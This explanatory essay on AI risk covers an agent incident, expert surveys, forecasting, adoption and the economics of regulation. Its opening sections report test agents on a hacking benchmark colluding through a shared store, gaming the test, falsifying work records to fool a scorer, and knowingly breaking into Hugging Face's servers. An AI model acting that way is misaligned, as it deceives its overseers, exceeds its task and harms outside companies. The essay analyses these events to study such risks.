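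On 8 July OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw, which the test's creators estimate is impossible in 30 to 40 per cent of the tasks. About 95 per cent of the agents that later joined the attack ran on an unreleased research model. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model whose cybersecurity filters OpenAI had switched off for the test.

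OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat and found traces of other agents in a software store they all used. One agent set up a message board there. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the correct answers without breaking into anything. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating, so they set out to deceive it. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others deliberately risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. At least 96 transcripts contain falsified records of what the agent had done, though all the falsifications the investigators noticed were small trials.

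The agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. On 11 July they gained control of some of the company's servers, and about 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to advance the cheating research and help their "peers".

### What the attack damaged

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached some internal datasets and credentials but did not tamper with its public models. The company rebuilt the affected computers, replaced the credentials and hired outside investigators. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) summarises later findings that the intruder also reached five customer datasets, a database and some source code repositories. The agents also got into accounts on four other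 public services, according to eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026). OpenAI says the attack did not affect its own customers' data.

Nobody was hurt, and the attack would probably rate a 2 or 3 on the survey's five-level scale, depending on the cost of the clean-up.

Safeguards on other models made the defence harder. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their filters could not distinguish a defender from an attacker and blocked the requests. The company then used an open Chinese model and finished the work in hours, when it would normally have taken days.

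### What the attack says about worse ones

In July, agents formed a large group without instructions, divided up the work and attacked a real company while recognising that they shouldn't. Until then, a sceptic could reasonably have doubted that they would do this. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

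The main obstacle to a catastrophe of this kind is that agents run on computers that people own and can switch off, but people have to notice the problem first. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity until 19 July, 11 days after the message board appeared and three days after Hugging Face had told the public about the break-in. Wijk and colleagues attribute the attack's decline on 12 July to a lack of useful results and to many of the agents reaching the end of their runs. Agents without such limits might have gone on for longer.

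But the agents were trying to pass a test, and they abandoned Hugging Face when it did not help them. In the cases the investigators saw, agents that falsified their records were trying to fool the scorer, not people. OpenAI could prevent a close repeat by isolating its tests properly and removing the impossible tasks. None of this suggests that the agents wanted power or would have fought to keep it.

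People who fear loss of control reply that an agent does not need to want power for its own sake to be dangerous. These agents treated another company's servers as a means to a better score, and a more capable agent might treat something far more important in the same way. The agreed scope of the investigation did not cover whether these agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances, or how their behaviour arose in training. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, to read the transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. One investigator, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". It is easier to support the claim that the attack was a major warning than the claim that it might be the last.

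### One disaster or many smaller harms

All three scenarios end in a single terrible event. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls this kind of danger decisive and contrasts it with an accumulative kind in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025). In her accumulative scenario, manipulation, surveillance, insecurity, economic disruption and loss of trust gradually weaken a society's institutions. Eventually a shock the society would once have survived causes it to collapse.

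As an example with invented figures, suppose a country can withstand any shock below a strength of 100, and a stronger one comes once a century on average. The yearly risk of collapse is about 1 per cent. If years of smaller harms from AI lower that limit to 60, and shocks stronger than 60 come every 20 years on average, the yearly risk rises to about 5 per cent. The shocks are no worse than before, so an inquiry into a collapse might blame the last shock and overlook AI's part in it.

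Kasirzadeh's argument connects today's fraud and misinformation to the most extreme outcomes, which people often discuss separately. Saeri and colleagues cite a related argument that governments and companies have to take account of ordinary people because they depend on their work and consent, and that this check may weaken as AI replaces people.

However, harms can also fade, or provoke a response that leaves a society stronger. To show that they accumulate, researchers would need evidence that institutions are taking longer to recover from shocks of a similar size. The evidence on political hostility and jobs is too mixed to show this. Incident data won't answer the question either. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* rates each incident separately, so, as MIT acknowledges, it misses harms that build up over many events.

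### The numbers people give

Saeri and colleagues used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. Between September and November 2025, they asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks. Each expert divided 100 points among the five levels of severity, first assuming that governments and companies added no new protections, and then assuming that they took "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures.

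| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Assuming no new measures, the average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. The chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 per cent or more if those 18 were independent, but the risks overlap a great deal. An AI-designed weapon, for example, could belong in either of the first two rows. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer that it is high.

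Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported that the experts saw a 20 per cent chance of AI either acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons or doing mass harm "that could kill millions". The experts' answers do not support that description, because a $100 billion loss with no deaths or a worldwide loss of privacy would also have counted as a catastrophe, and the survey does not show which of these outcomes each expert had in mind.

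The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes. Saeri and colleagues give a range of 16.9 to 26.4 per cent for dangerous capabilities, but this is the uncertainty in the panel's average, not the spread of opinion. Experts answered only on subjects they knew, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. Letting them answer this way may have raised the estimates, since people who study a danger tend to worry about it. Only 20 per cent of those the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. The panel finished eight months before the attack on Hugging Face, so its answers do not reflect that event.

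The comparison between the two columns is more useful to the case for regulation than either column alone. The experts thought sensible measures would cut the chance of catastrophe from these four risks by roughly 40 to 60 per cent. But each expert had to imagine the measures, which could include voluntary steps by companies as well as laws.

### How far the answers differ

Other groups have answered different questions, which makes their figures hard to compare.

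| Who answered | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Forecasters with good records, same tournament | The same | 0.4% |
| Nearly 2,800 AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | AI causes extinction or a similarly severe, permanent loss of human power | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| 46 experts on biology and biosecurity, 2025 | A human-caused epidemic kills over 100,000 people, per year | 0.3%, or 1.5% with more capable AI |

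The AI experts and forecasters in the tournament exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates still differed by a factor of about eight. Saeri and colleagues report that estimates of the chance of catastrophe for 2030 from such tournaments ranged from 0.01 to 0.35 per cent. These estimates are far below their own panel's, but the tournaments defined a catastrophe as requiring about 800 million deaths.

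The survey of AI researchers produced inconsistent estimates. Some respondents estimated the chance that AI would, for any reason, cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human power, and their median answer was 5 per cent. Others estimated the chance that this would happen because people could not control AI, and their median answer was 10 per cent. The second probability cannot be higher than the first, because it covers only one of the ways that AI could cause this outcome.

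In the Forecasting Research Institute's study of epidemics, the higher figure applied if AI could match a team of expert virologists on a difficult test. Most of the study's experts did not expect this until after 2030, but a model seems to have done it before the study came out. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders would bring the yearly risk back down to 0.4 per cent.

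Researchers build quantitative risk models to rely less on a single guess. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Barrett, Murray and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of particular types of cyberattack. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the number of attacks per attacker, the chance that an attack succeeds and the damage per successful attack. Experts, some of them simulated by language models, then estimated how AI would change each factor. If AI doubled the number of attackers and raised each of the other three factors by half, expected damage would be 6.75 times as high. This method lets researchers check each factor separately, but errors multiply too, so if all four estimates are double what they should be, the total is 16 times too high.

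### Whether such probabilities mean anything

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of an AI catastrophe, because nobody has a sound method of estimating them. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of similar journeys, but no past event is similar enough to human extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from asteroids using well-tested physics, but there is no comparable theory of AI. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and they think expressing it as a number makes it look more precise than it is.

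A forecaster's good record is weak evidence that their estimates of rare disasters are accurate. Forecasters often score themselves by squaring the difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives a 1 per cent chance to an event with a one-in-a-million chance will usually lose only 0.0001 points, so they could overestimate rare disasters 10,000-fold and still have an excellent record.

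Narayanan and Kapoor also call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues the wrong goals with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk, meaning that we do not know whether the true risk is zero. By contrast, we know that an asteroid strike can happen and are uncertain only about when. They think further research could settle whether the misalignment risk is real, and that in the meantime governments should avoid drastic policies that make sense only if it is.

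People who use the probabilities reply that governments cannot avoid them. If Congress rejects a rule that would cost $1 billion a year and might prevent a $100 billion loss, it is in effect judging that the rule would cut the yearly risk by less than one percentage point. The writer Scott Alexander adds that a number is at least clearer than a phrase such as "a real possibility", which one reader may take to mean 5 per cent and another 50. Saeri and colleagues note that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks.

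This reply shows that a decision implies some probability, but it does not make anyone's estimate accurate. Rough numbers are good enough when every plausible figure leads to the same choice. If the $1 billion rule would halve the risk, it is worth having at a yearly risk of 4 or 2.5 per cent, but not at 0.2 per cent. Since the estimates of the informed groups in the tournament differed by more than a factor of two, we cannot decide a case like that from the numbers alone.

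The objection is also much weaker for cyberattacks and epidemics than for loss of control, because cyberattacks and epidemics have already happened and researchers can measure how much AI helps with particular steps. The July attack removed most of the doubt about whether agents will knowingly act against their developers' wishes. It left open whether an agent could do so on a scale that people could not stop, which Narayanan and Kapoor call speculative.

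### What insurers will cover

Insurers have to price risk, but some are trying to avoid pricing the risks of AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related liabilities from certain policies, though AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for the industry, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. But since 2025, some insurers at Lloyd's of London have covered losses from chatbot mistakes.

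Exclusions do not show that insurers expect a catastrophe. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the newspaper that the industry could afford a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not a mistake by one AI developer that caused 10,000 losses at once.

Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, it will pay about $100 million a year on average and hardly ever more than $130 million. If all 10,000 customers rely on the same model and a fault in it would affect them all, the average is still $100 million, but there is a 1 per cent chance of a $10 billion bill that would bankrupt the insurer. Losses have already followed this pattern. In July 2024 a single faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers.

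Narayanan and Kapoor expect insurers to encourage safety by charging careless companies more. That can work for harms such as a chatbot inventing a refund policy, but it can't discourage carelessness about risks that insurers exclude. In the 1950s, American insurers were similarly unwilling to cover the full cost of a nuclear accident. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which required reactor operators to buy as much insurance as the market would sell, promised public money for damage beyond that and capped the total liability. The nuclear industry also accepted federal licensing and inspection. Frontier AI has no comparable arrangement.

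## How soon widespread harm could come

The date of widespread harm depends on how fast AI's capabilities improve, how fast people put them to use, and how long a harm lasts before anyone notices it and traces it to AI. These happen at different speeds, and people often confuse them. AI could become able to design a dangerous virus by 2028 without anyone releasing one that year, and a harm that makes the news in 2028 may have begun in 2024.

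### Why a powerful technology can spread slowly

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if its capabilities keep improving quickly. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they divide AI's path from the laboratory into society into four stages, each slowed by its own set of factors.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop a method, such as the large language model | Computing costs, and a habit of crowding round the same few ideas |
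| Innovation | Developers build products with it, such as a code editor | A product has to work reliably, which is harder than passing a test |
| Adoption | A person or company decides to use the product | Learning takes time, and mistakes can be expensive |
| Diffusion | Use spreads through society | Organisations, laws and habits have to change |

Their main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity barely affected productivity. Factory owners gained little by swapping a steam engine for an electric motor. The large gains came when they redesigned whole factories around the production line and changed how they hired and trained people.

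Narayanan and Kapoor think that uses with serious consequences spread most slowly. They studied about 50 applications that are used to make decisions about people by predicting their behavior, such as whether they will commit another crime. Most relied on statistical techniques that are decades old. More complex models are riskier because their faults are harder to find. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis.

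Regulation enforces some of this caution, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they have seen no rapid adoption in consequential tasks even where regulation is absent. If they are right, caution slows the growing use that multiplies harm in step 2 of the argument, even without regulation. The sepsis tool doesn't fit this pattern well, because hundreds of American hospitals had installed it before independent researchers published its failure rate.

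### The AI Futures Project's reply

The AI Futures Project is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. The group's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the case that AI will diffuse slowly, on five grounds.

- *The boldest adopters set the pace.* Hospitals and courts are unusually careful. X released an untested update to its chatbot Grok, which then called itself "MechaHitler". X withdrew it briefly and brought it back, and millions of people went on asking it factual questions.
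- *Chatbots bypass institutions.* A hospital needs meetings, a contract and training sessions to install a sepsis predictor, but a doctor can simply open ChatGPT. In one study the group cites, 76 per cent of doctors used it for clinical decisions.
- *A few adopters matter most.* These are the AI companies themselves, governments and armed forces. AI companies can use a new model immediately, and in one survey 51 per cent of government employees used AI daily or several times a week.
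- *AI may learn faster.* Narayanan and Kapoor point out that driverless cars needed two decades of practice. A teenager needs a few months, so the delay may come from how inefficiently today's AI learns from experience.
- *AI will improve AI.* The group expects a loop of self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and to produce models that overcome many of the other obstacles.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered some of this in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a capability, from diffusion, which requires people to use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its slower but more capable "thinking" models, fewer than 1 per cent of ChatGPT's users were using them on a given day. They also cite an American Medical Association survey in which only 12 per cent of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis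 in 2024, up from 11 per cent the year before. Many others used AI for tasks such as transcribing dictated notes. The difference between this 12 per cent and the other survey's 76 per cent probably has more to do with what each survey counted as clinical use than with how doctors behave.

### What the adoption figures show

By late 2026 there was enough American data to test both views.

| Measure | Earlier figure | Later figure |
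|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | 18% (winter 2025–26) | 25% (late 2026) |
| Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 33% (August 2024) | 45% (May 2026) |
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (spring 2026) |
| Work hours saved by it | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (spring 2026) |

The business figures come from the Census Bureau's survey, as reported in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) and *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The figures for workers and hours come from a separate national survey, summarised in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Equitable Growth, 2026) and *Does generative AI save time at work?* (The FRED Blog). Workers estimated their own time savings, so the last row is approximate.

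These numbers mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. Many people use AI, but few use it for much of their work. Equitable Growth reports that at least a fifth of workers use it in more than 80 per cent of occupations, yet at least half use it for fewer than 3 per cent of job tasks. Bonney and colleagues found that 57 per cent of businesses with AI used it in three or fewer functions, most often sales and marketing. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) describes a Gallup survey for the third quarter of 2026, in which 53 per cent of employees used AI at work at least a few times a year but only 16 per cent did so daily.

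Adoption by occupation only partly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view. It is low in nursing, at about 10 per cent, and among medical secretaries, at 17 per cent, where researchers had predicted 61. Privacy rules and the harm errors can cause seem to hold it back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But 85 per cent of information security analysts, 82 per cent of network administrators and about 80 per cent of chief executives use AI. Mistakes in these jobs can also do serious harm. A network administrator's error, for example, can shut down a hospital. Some employees also use AI before their employers adopt it. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) estimates that 18 per cent of firms and 41 per cent of workers were using AI at the end of 2025. Much of that gap arises because big firms employ more people and are more likely to adopt AI, but Bonney and colleagues also found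 workers using AI at firms that had not adopted it.

The AI Futures Project is clearly right that AI companies adopt their own models quickly. Anthropic's promise to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for AI research would be meaningless if they didn't. The attack on Hugging Face also weakens a central claim of the normal-technology view, that risks arise when people deploy AI and not while they develop it. Most of the agents in that attack ran on a model that OpenAI had never released.

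*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* disagree less about the next few years than their titles suggest. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), people from both sides agree that AI will spread gradually until there is "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their view will have failed if someone develops and deploys such a system within a decade. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, each two to four years later than they had given that April.

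Both camps also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. That already looks too cautious, since AI systems solved several of the best-known open problems in mathematics in 2026. In the same year, the share of businesses using AI rose by seven percentage points. Use is growing more slowly than capabilities, so harms that depend on companies reorganising their work, such as mass unemployment, will come only as fast as use spreads.

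### Attackers do not have to wait

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that an attacker can misuse AI to cause harm without the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for slow economic change therefore doesn't imply that misuse will come slowly. A bank that adopts an AI agent has to train staff, satisfy regulators and make sure the agent almost never fails, while a thief can use an agent that succeeds only once in a hundred attempts.

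They also think that freely available models are at most a few months behind the best ones. If so, a company that withholds a dangerous capability gives defenders only months to prepare. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, seem to agree. In June 2026 they warned that AI was accelerating cyber threats and that assumptions about cyber risk could go out of date "in months, not years" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*). Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the agencies believe that nobody can now reserve AI's hacking abilities for well-meaning users.

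Some attackers have already adopted AI more thoroughly than most businesses. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes a group known as Jasper Sleet, whose members use false identities to get remote jobs at Western technology companies. They use AI to create the identities, disguise their faces in video interviews, answer messages and do the work, so one operative can hold three or four jobs at once.

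Still, Saxe asks in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* what cultural and organisational barriers slow attackers down, and which goals a frontier model would let them achieve that they couldn't already. A criminal gang that makes good money from stolen passwords has little reason to learn a new method. Limited computing power was another barrier for Mythos, an Anthropic model that is unusually good at finding software flaws, though Vicens (2026) quotes a security specialist who expected that to be "solved pretty quickly".

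Slow diffusion may even make misuse worse, because it delays defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems at real risk. These organisations take the longest to buy, test and install anything. Kapoor and Narayanan also recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines before companies learned to protect themselves. The internet's economic effects took far longer to arrive.

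AI-assisted crime could cause widespread harm within a few years of AI gaining the necessary capability, even before most offices use AI for more than simple tasks such as drafting emails. A biological attack would probably take longer because the attacker would also need materials and laboratory skill.

### How long harm takes to come to light

Harm can be widespread for years before officials recognise it. Three cases from earlier in the debate have clear dates.

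| | Robodebt (Australia) | Character.AI companions | Grok's fake nudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wide use | Mid-2015 | September 2022 | Late December 2025 |
| First warning | Late 2014: government lawyers doubt the method is legal | March 2023: a Belgian man's suicide is linked to another company's chatbot | May 2025: reporters find that Grok will undress women in photographs |
| Official recognition | November 2019: the government concedes in court | September 2025: federal inquiry into companion chatbots | Early January 2026: regulators investigate |
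| First general remedy | Mid-2020: refunds | November 2025: limits on under-18s | Mid-January 2026: restrictions on editing photographs |
| From wide use to remedy | About 5 years | Just over 3 years | Under a month |

Three cases are too few for an average, but the reasons for the differences are fairly clear. Grok posted its images in public, where victims, reporters and regulators could see them and nobody could dispute that Grok had made them. Conversations with a companion chatbot are private, and a grieving family may not find them for months. A person who received a Robodebt notice saw only their own wrong bill and had no way of knowing that hundreds of thousands of others had received one too.

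The dates also show that noticing a harm often takes less time than getting officials to recognize it. In all three cases, someone warned of the harm well before official recognition, and in two, the warning came before wide use began. Australian officials went ahead despite written doubts from their own lawyers, so a better system for detecting harm would have done little to stop them.

AI companies can be slow to discover or disclose incidents. Herbosch, writing for LawAI, mentions two that became public only after the July attack on Hugging Face. One, in May 2026, involved RubyGems, a public library of software, and the other was a June breach of an Australian government health portal. Anyone who judged the safety of AI agents from the public record at the start of July would have missed both.

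A delay in discovering harm matters more when use is growing. If the number of people using a faulty product doubles every year and the fault takes three years to discover, the product will have eight times as many users by then as when the harm began. Some widespread harm from the AI of 2026 may already have started.

### Forecasts with a date and a threshold

Most forecasters predict when AI will reach certain capabilities, as *AI 2027* does, and few predict when it will cause harm. The best exception is the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. Participants estimated the chance of human extinction from AI, and also the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimates were much higher for later dates.

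| AI causes such a catastrophe by | AI experts | Forecasters with good records |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.35% | 0.01% |
| 2050 | 5% | 0.73% |
| 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |

The experts' answers imply that the yearly risk is highest between 2030 and 2050, at roughly 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.14 between 2050 and 2100. The forecasters' answers imply a similar pattern, but with much lower risk. Both groups answered before ChatGPT existed, so harm may come sooner than they estimated.

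A predicted date for widespread harm means little without a threshold for how much harm counts. The MIT survey, which gave much higher figures for 2030, counted a $100 billion loss as a catastrophe.

The institute has also run a standing panel of AI experts since 2025. The panel's median forecast was that generative AI would assist 18 per cent of American work hours by 2030. The forecast is about exposure to AI rather than harm, but it is easy to check. If the share keeps growing at the same percentage rate as it has since late 2024, it will reach 18 per cent during 2030. If it grows by the same number of percentage points each year, it will be only 12 or 13 per cent at the end of 2030. Nobody can yet tell which pattern the growth is following.

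### The record of earlier warnings

People have been warning of harm from AI for long enough that some of their predictions can be scored.

| Warning | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019: GPT-2 could help people mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations | Came true, but years later and with better models |
| Many commentators, 2023–24: deepfakes would swing the 2024 elections | The fakes appeared, but researchers found no measurable effect on results |
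| Yampolskiy, 2016: AI failures would become more frequent and more serious | More frequent: very probably. More serious: unclear |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016: within five years AI would outdo radiologists, so hospitals should stop training them | Wrong about the jobs |
| Various forecasts of mass layoffs | Had not happened by late 2026 |

OpenAI at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and released it in stages. At the final release in November 2019, OpenAI said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 wrote too poorly to be much use to propagandists. The kind of misuse OpenAI had feared came about four years after it first withheld the model. By May 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, the monitoring company NewsGuard had found 49 news sites that appeared to be written almost entirely by AI, and it later counted more than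 a thousand.

The election warnings were wrong for a different reason. The technology was ready, and in January 2024 thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a fake version of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But to affect an election, a fake has to reach people, convince them and change how they vote, and most voters have already made up their minds. A discussion on Second Thoughts quotes an *AI 2027* co-author as admitting that AI propaganda "hasn't been as effective as feared".

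Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who collects examples of AI failure, gave no date or threshold for his prediction, so it could hardly turn out wrong. Incident counts have risen steeply. Better reporting explains part of the rise, but AI use has grown so much that total failures have almost certainly increased. The evidence that failures have become more serious is much weaker. Robodebt, which began before Yampolskiy made the prediction, did more documented harm than most later incidents. The attack on Hugging Face was more alarming than anything in the 2016 records, but it injured no one.

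Hinton, who later shared a Nobel prize for his work on neural networks, was much more specific. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk at the World Bank, Narayanan notes that radiology is now projected to grow for decades, and that this doesn't seem to be because radiologists can do something AI can't. Forecasts of general job losses have missed for similar reasons. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* that Goldman Sachs thinks the wave is only delayed, and expects companies to keep hiring and firing few people for another year.

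Forecasters have generally been better at predicting technology than its effects on society. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, published a scenario of what 2026 would look like. AI as Normal Technology calls its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but says its predictions of social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as Kokotajlo has conceded. Forecasters also miss harms that do occur. Few people predicted "AI psychosis", in which a person develops delusions during long conversations with a chatbot that agrees with everything, and the first widespread harm may likewise be one that nobody has put a date on.

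### Missed dates

If a predicted disaster doesn't happen by the forecast date, readers should trust the forecaster's reasoning less, especially if the forecast was confident. For example, a reader might think two forecasters are equally likely to be right, where one gives an 80 per cent chance of a major AI disaster by 2030 and the other gives 10 per cent. If 2030 passes without a disaster, the chance that the first forecaster is the right one should fall from 50 per cent to about 18 per cent. If that forecaster had given 30 per cent instead, it should fall only to about 44 per cent.

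None of this refutes the claim that the disaster will come eventually, because that claim gives no date. But readers who believed it on that forecaster's authority now have one less reason to believe it.

When a warning about AI does not come true, the reason matters more than the error. GPT-2 was too weak to do what OpenAI feared, so the warning became more credible as models improved. The deepfakes of 2024 could deceive people but did not measurably change election results, so better deepfakes are not obviously more dangerous to elections. Hinton's prediction about radiologists failed because he misjudged how hospitals would use the technology, and a more accurate model would not have corrected that. Anyone who repeats an old warning with a later date should therefore be able to explain what was missing the first time and why it will be present next time.

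## Whether to regulate before the harm is seen

Lawmakers have to decide what to do about AI without knowing when, or whether, a predicted harm will come. Step 6 of the argument holds that they should make rules before any harm is seen. Rules made afterward may come too late, although a legislature that has seen the damage knows what it is trying to prevent.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge, who studied how societies control technology, described this problem in 1980, in a passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. He argued that while a technology is young enough to control, "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling it. By the time those consequences are plain, control "has become costly and slow". People adjust their lives and businesses to a technology as it spreads, and *Social Control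 of Technological Risks* points out that those with an interest in keeping it then obstruct attempts to restrict it. A company that has replaced its call centre with chatbots will resist a rule requiring human staff much harder than it would have before the switch.

Collingridge proposed remedies for his dilemma, which include keeping several options open and preferring technologies that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling complain that people who cite the dilemma often neglect these remedies. For example, a hospital that keeps enough staff to read scans without AI can drop a faulty system in a day, even if it didn't predict the fault.

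The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar "evidence dilemma". AI's capabilities improve from month to month, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and major laws usually take years. A government that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm, while one that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work. For example, some rules apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power. Developers have since learned to improve models by letting them use more computing power when they answer, which these thresholds don't count.

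Both dilemmas describe two ways of going wrong without settling which is worse. Economists have tried to work that out.

### The case for going slowly

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that is very productive but might be disastrous. Their model has six parts.

- *Output.* A sector of the economy that uses the old technology produces *Q*ₒ a year, which grows at the rate *g*ₒ. If it switches, it produces *αQ*ₙ, where *α* measures how well the new technology suits it. *Q*ₙ grows at a faster rate, *g*ₙ.
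- *Disaster.* The chance that the new technology has disastrous uses is *μ*. If it does, the disaster arrives at a rate of *λ* a year.
- *Damage.* After a disaster, a sector using the new technology causes damage of *δQ*ₙ a year. A more capable technology therefore does more damage.
- *Irreversibility.* With probability *η*, a sector that is using the new technology when disaster strikes can never go back to the old one.
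- *Learning.* Each year without a disaster lowers *μ*, however many or few sectors use the technology.
- *Discounting.* People value future gains and losses less the later they come, at a rate of *ρ* a year.

In the main version, *δ* is at least as large as *α*, so after a disaster the damage wipes out everything the new technology produces. Before a disaster, a sector should use the new technology only if:

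*αQ*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > *μλη* × [*Q*ₒ/(*ρ* − *g*ₒ) + (*δ* − *α*)*Q*ₙ/(*ρ* − *g*ₙ)]

The left side is what the sector gains this year by switching. On the right, *μλη* is the yearly chance that a disaster happens and leaves the sector stuck. The square brackets contain the loss from being stuck, which is the old technology's forgone output plus any damage beyond what the new technology produces. Dividing by *ρ* minus a growth rate adds up this loss over all future years.

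As years pass without a disaster, *μ* falls and the new technology's advantage over the old one grows. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage meet the condition first, and those where it would do the most meet it last. Gradual adoption lets society enjoy some of the benefits while it learns, without leaving much of the economy stuck with the technology if it proves harmful.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20 per cent chance that the new technology is disastrous. If it is, the disaster takes 20 years on average to arrive, half the sectors using the technology cannot switch back to the old one, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that the technology is disastrous falls to about 8 per cent. If the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the new one by 2.6 per cent, the new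 one should take about 40 years to reach every sector.

### Why faster progress can call for more patience

If the new technology instead grows by 3.8 per cent a year, full adoption should take almost 60 years. The table applies the condition to a sector where damage would be three times output, after 30 years without visible harm. Amounts in the table are percentages of the old technology's output.

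| | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain this year from switching | 20% | 72% |
| Expected loss this year from switching | 29% | 233% |

The sector should wait in both cases. Faster growth more than triples the gain, but it multiplies the expected loss by eight because the damage would also grow faster and continue forever. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, damage that starts at $1 a year and grows by 2.6 per cent annually is equivalent to losing about $71 today. If it grows by 3.8 per cent, it is equivalent to losing $500. Waiting also sacrifices relatively little, since most of the faster technology's benefits lie far in the future.

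The faster technology should still start spreading sooner, since by the same formula the first sectors should adopt it after about nine years, compared with 18 for the slower one. The slower technology overtakes it after about 22 years.

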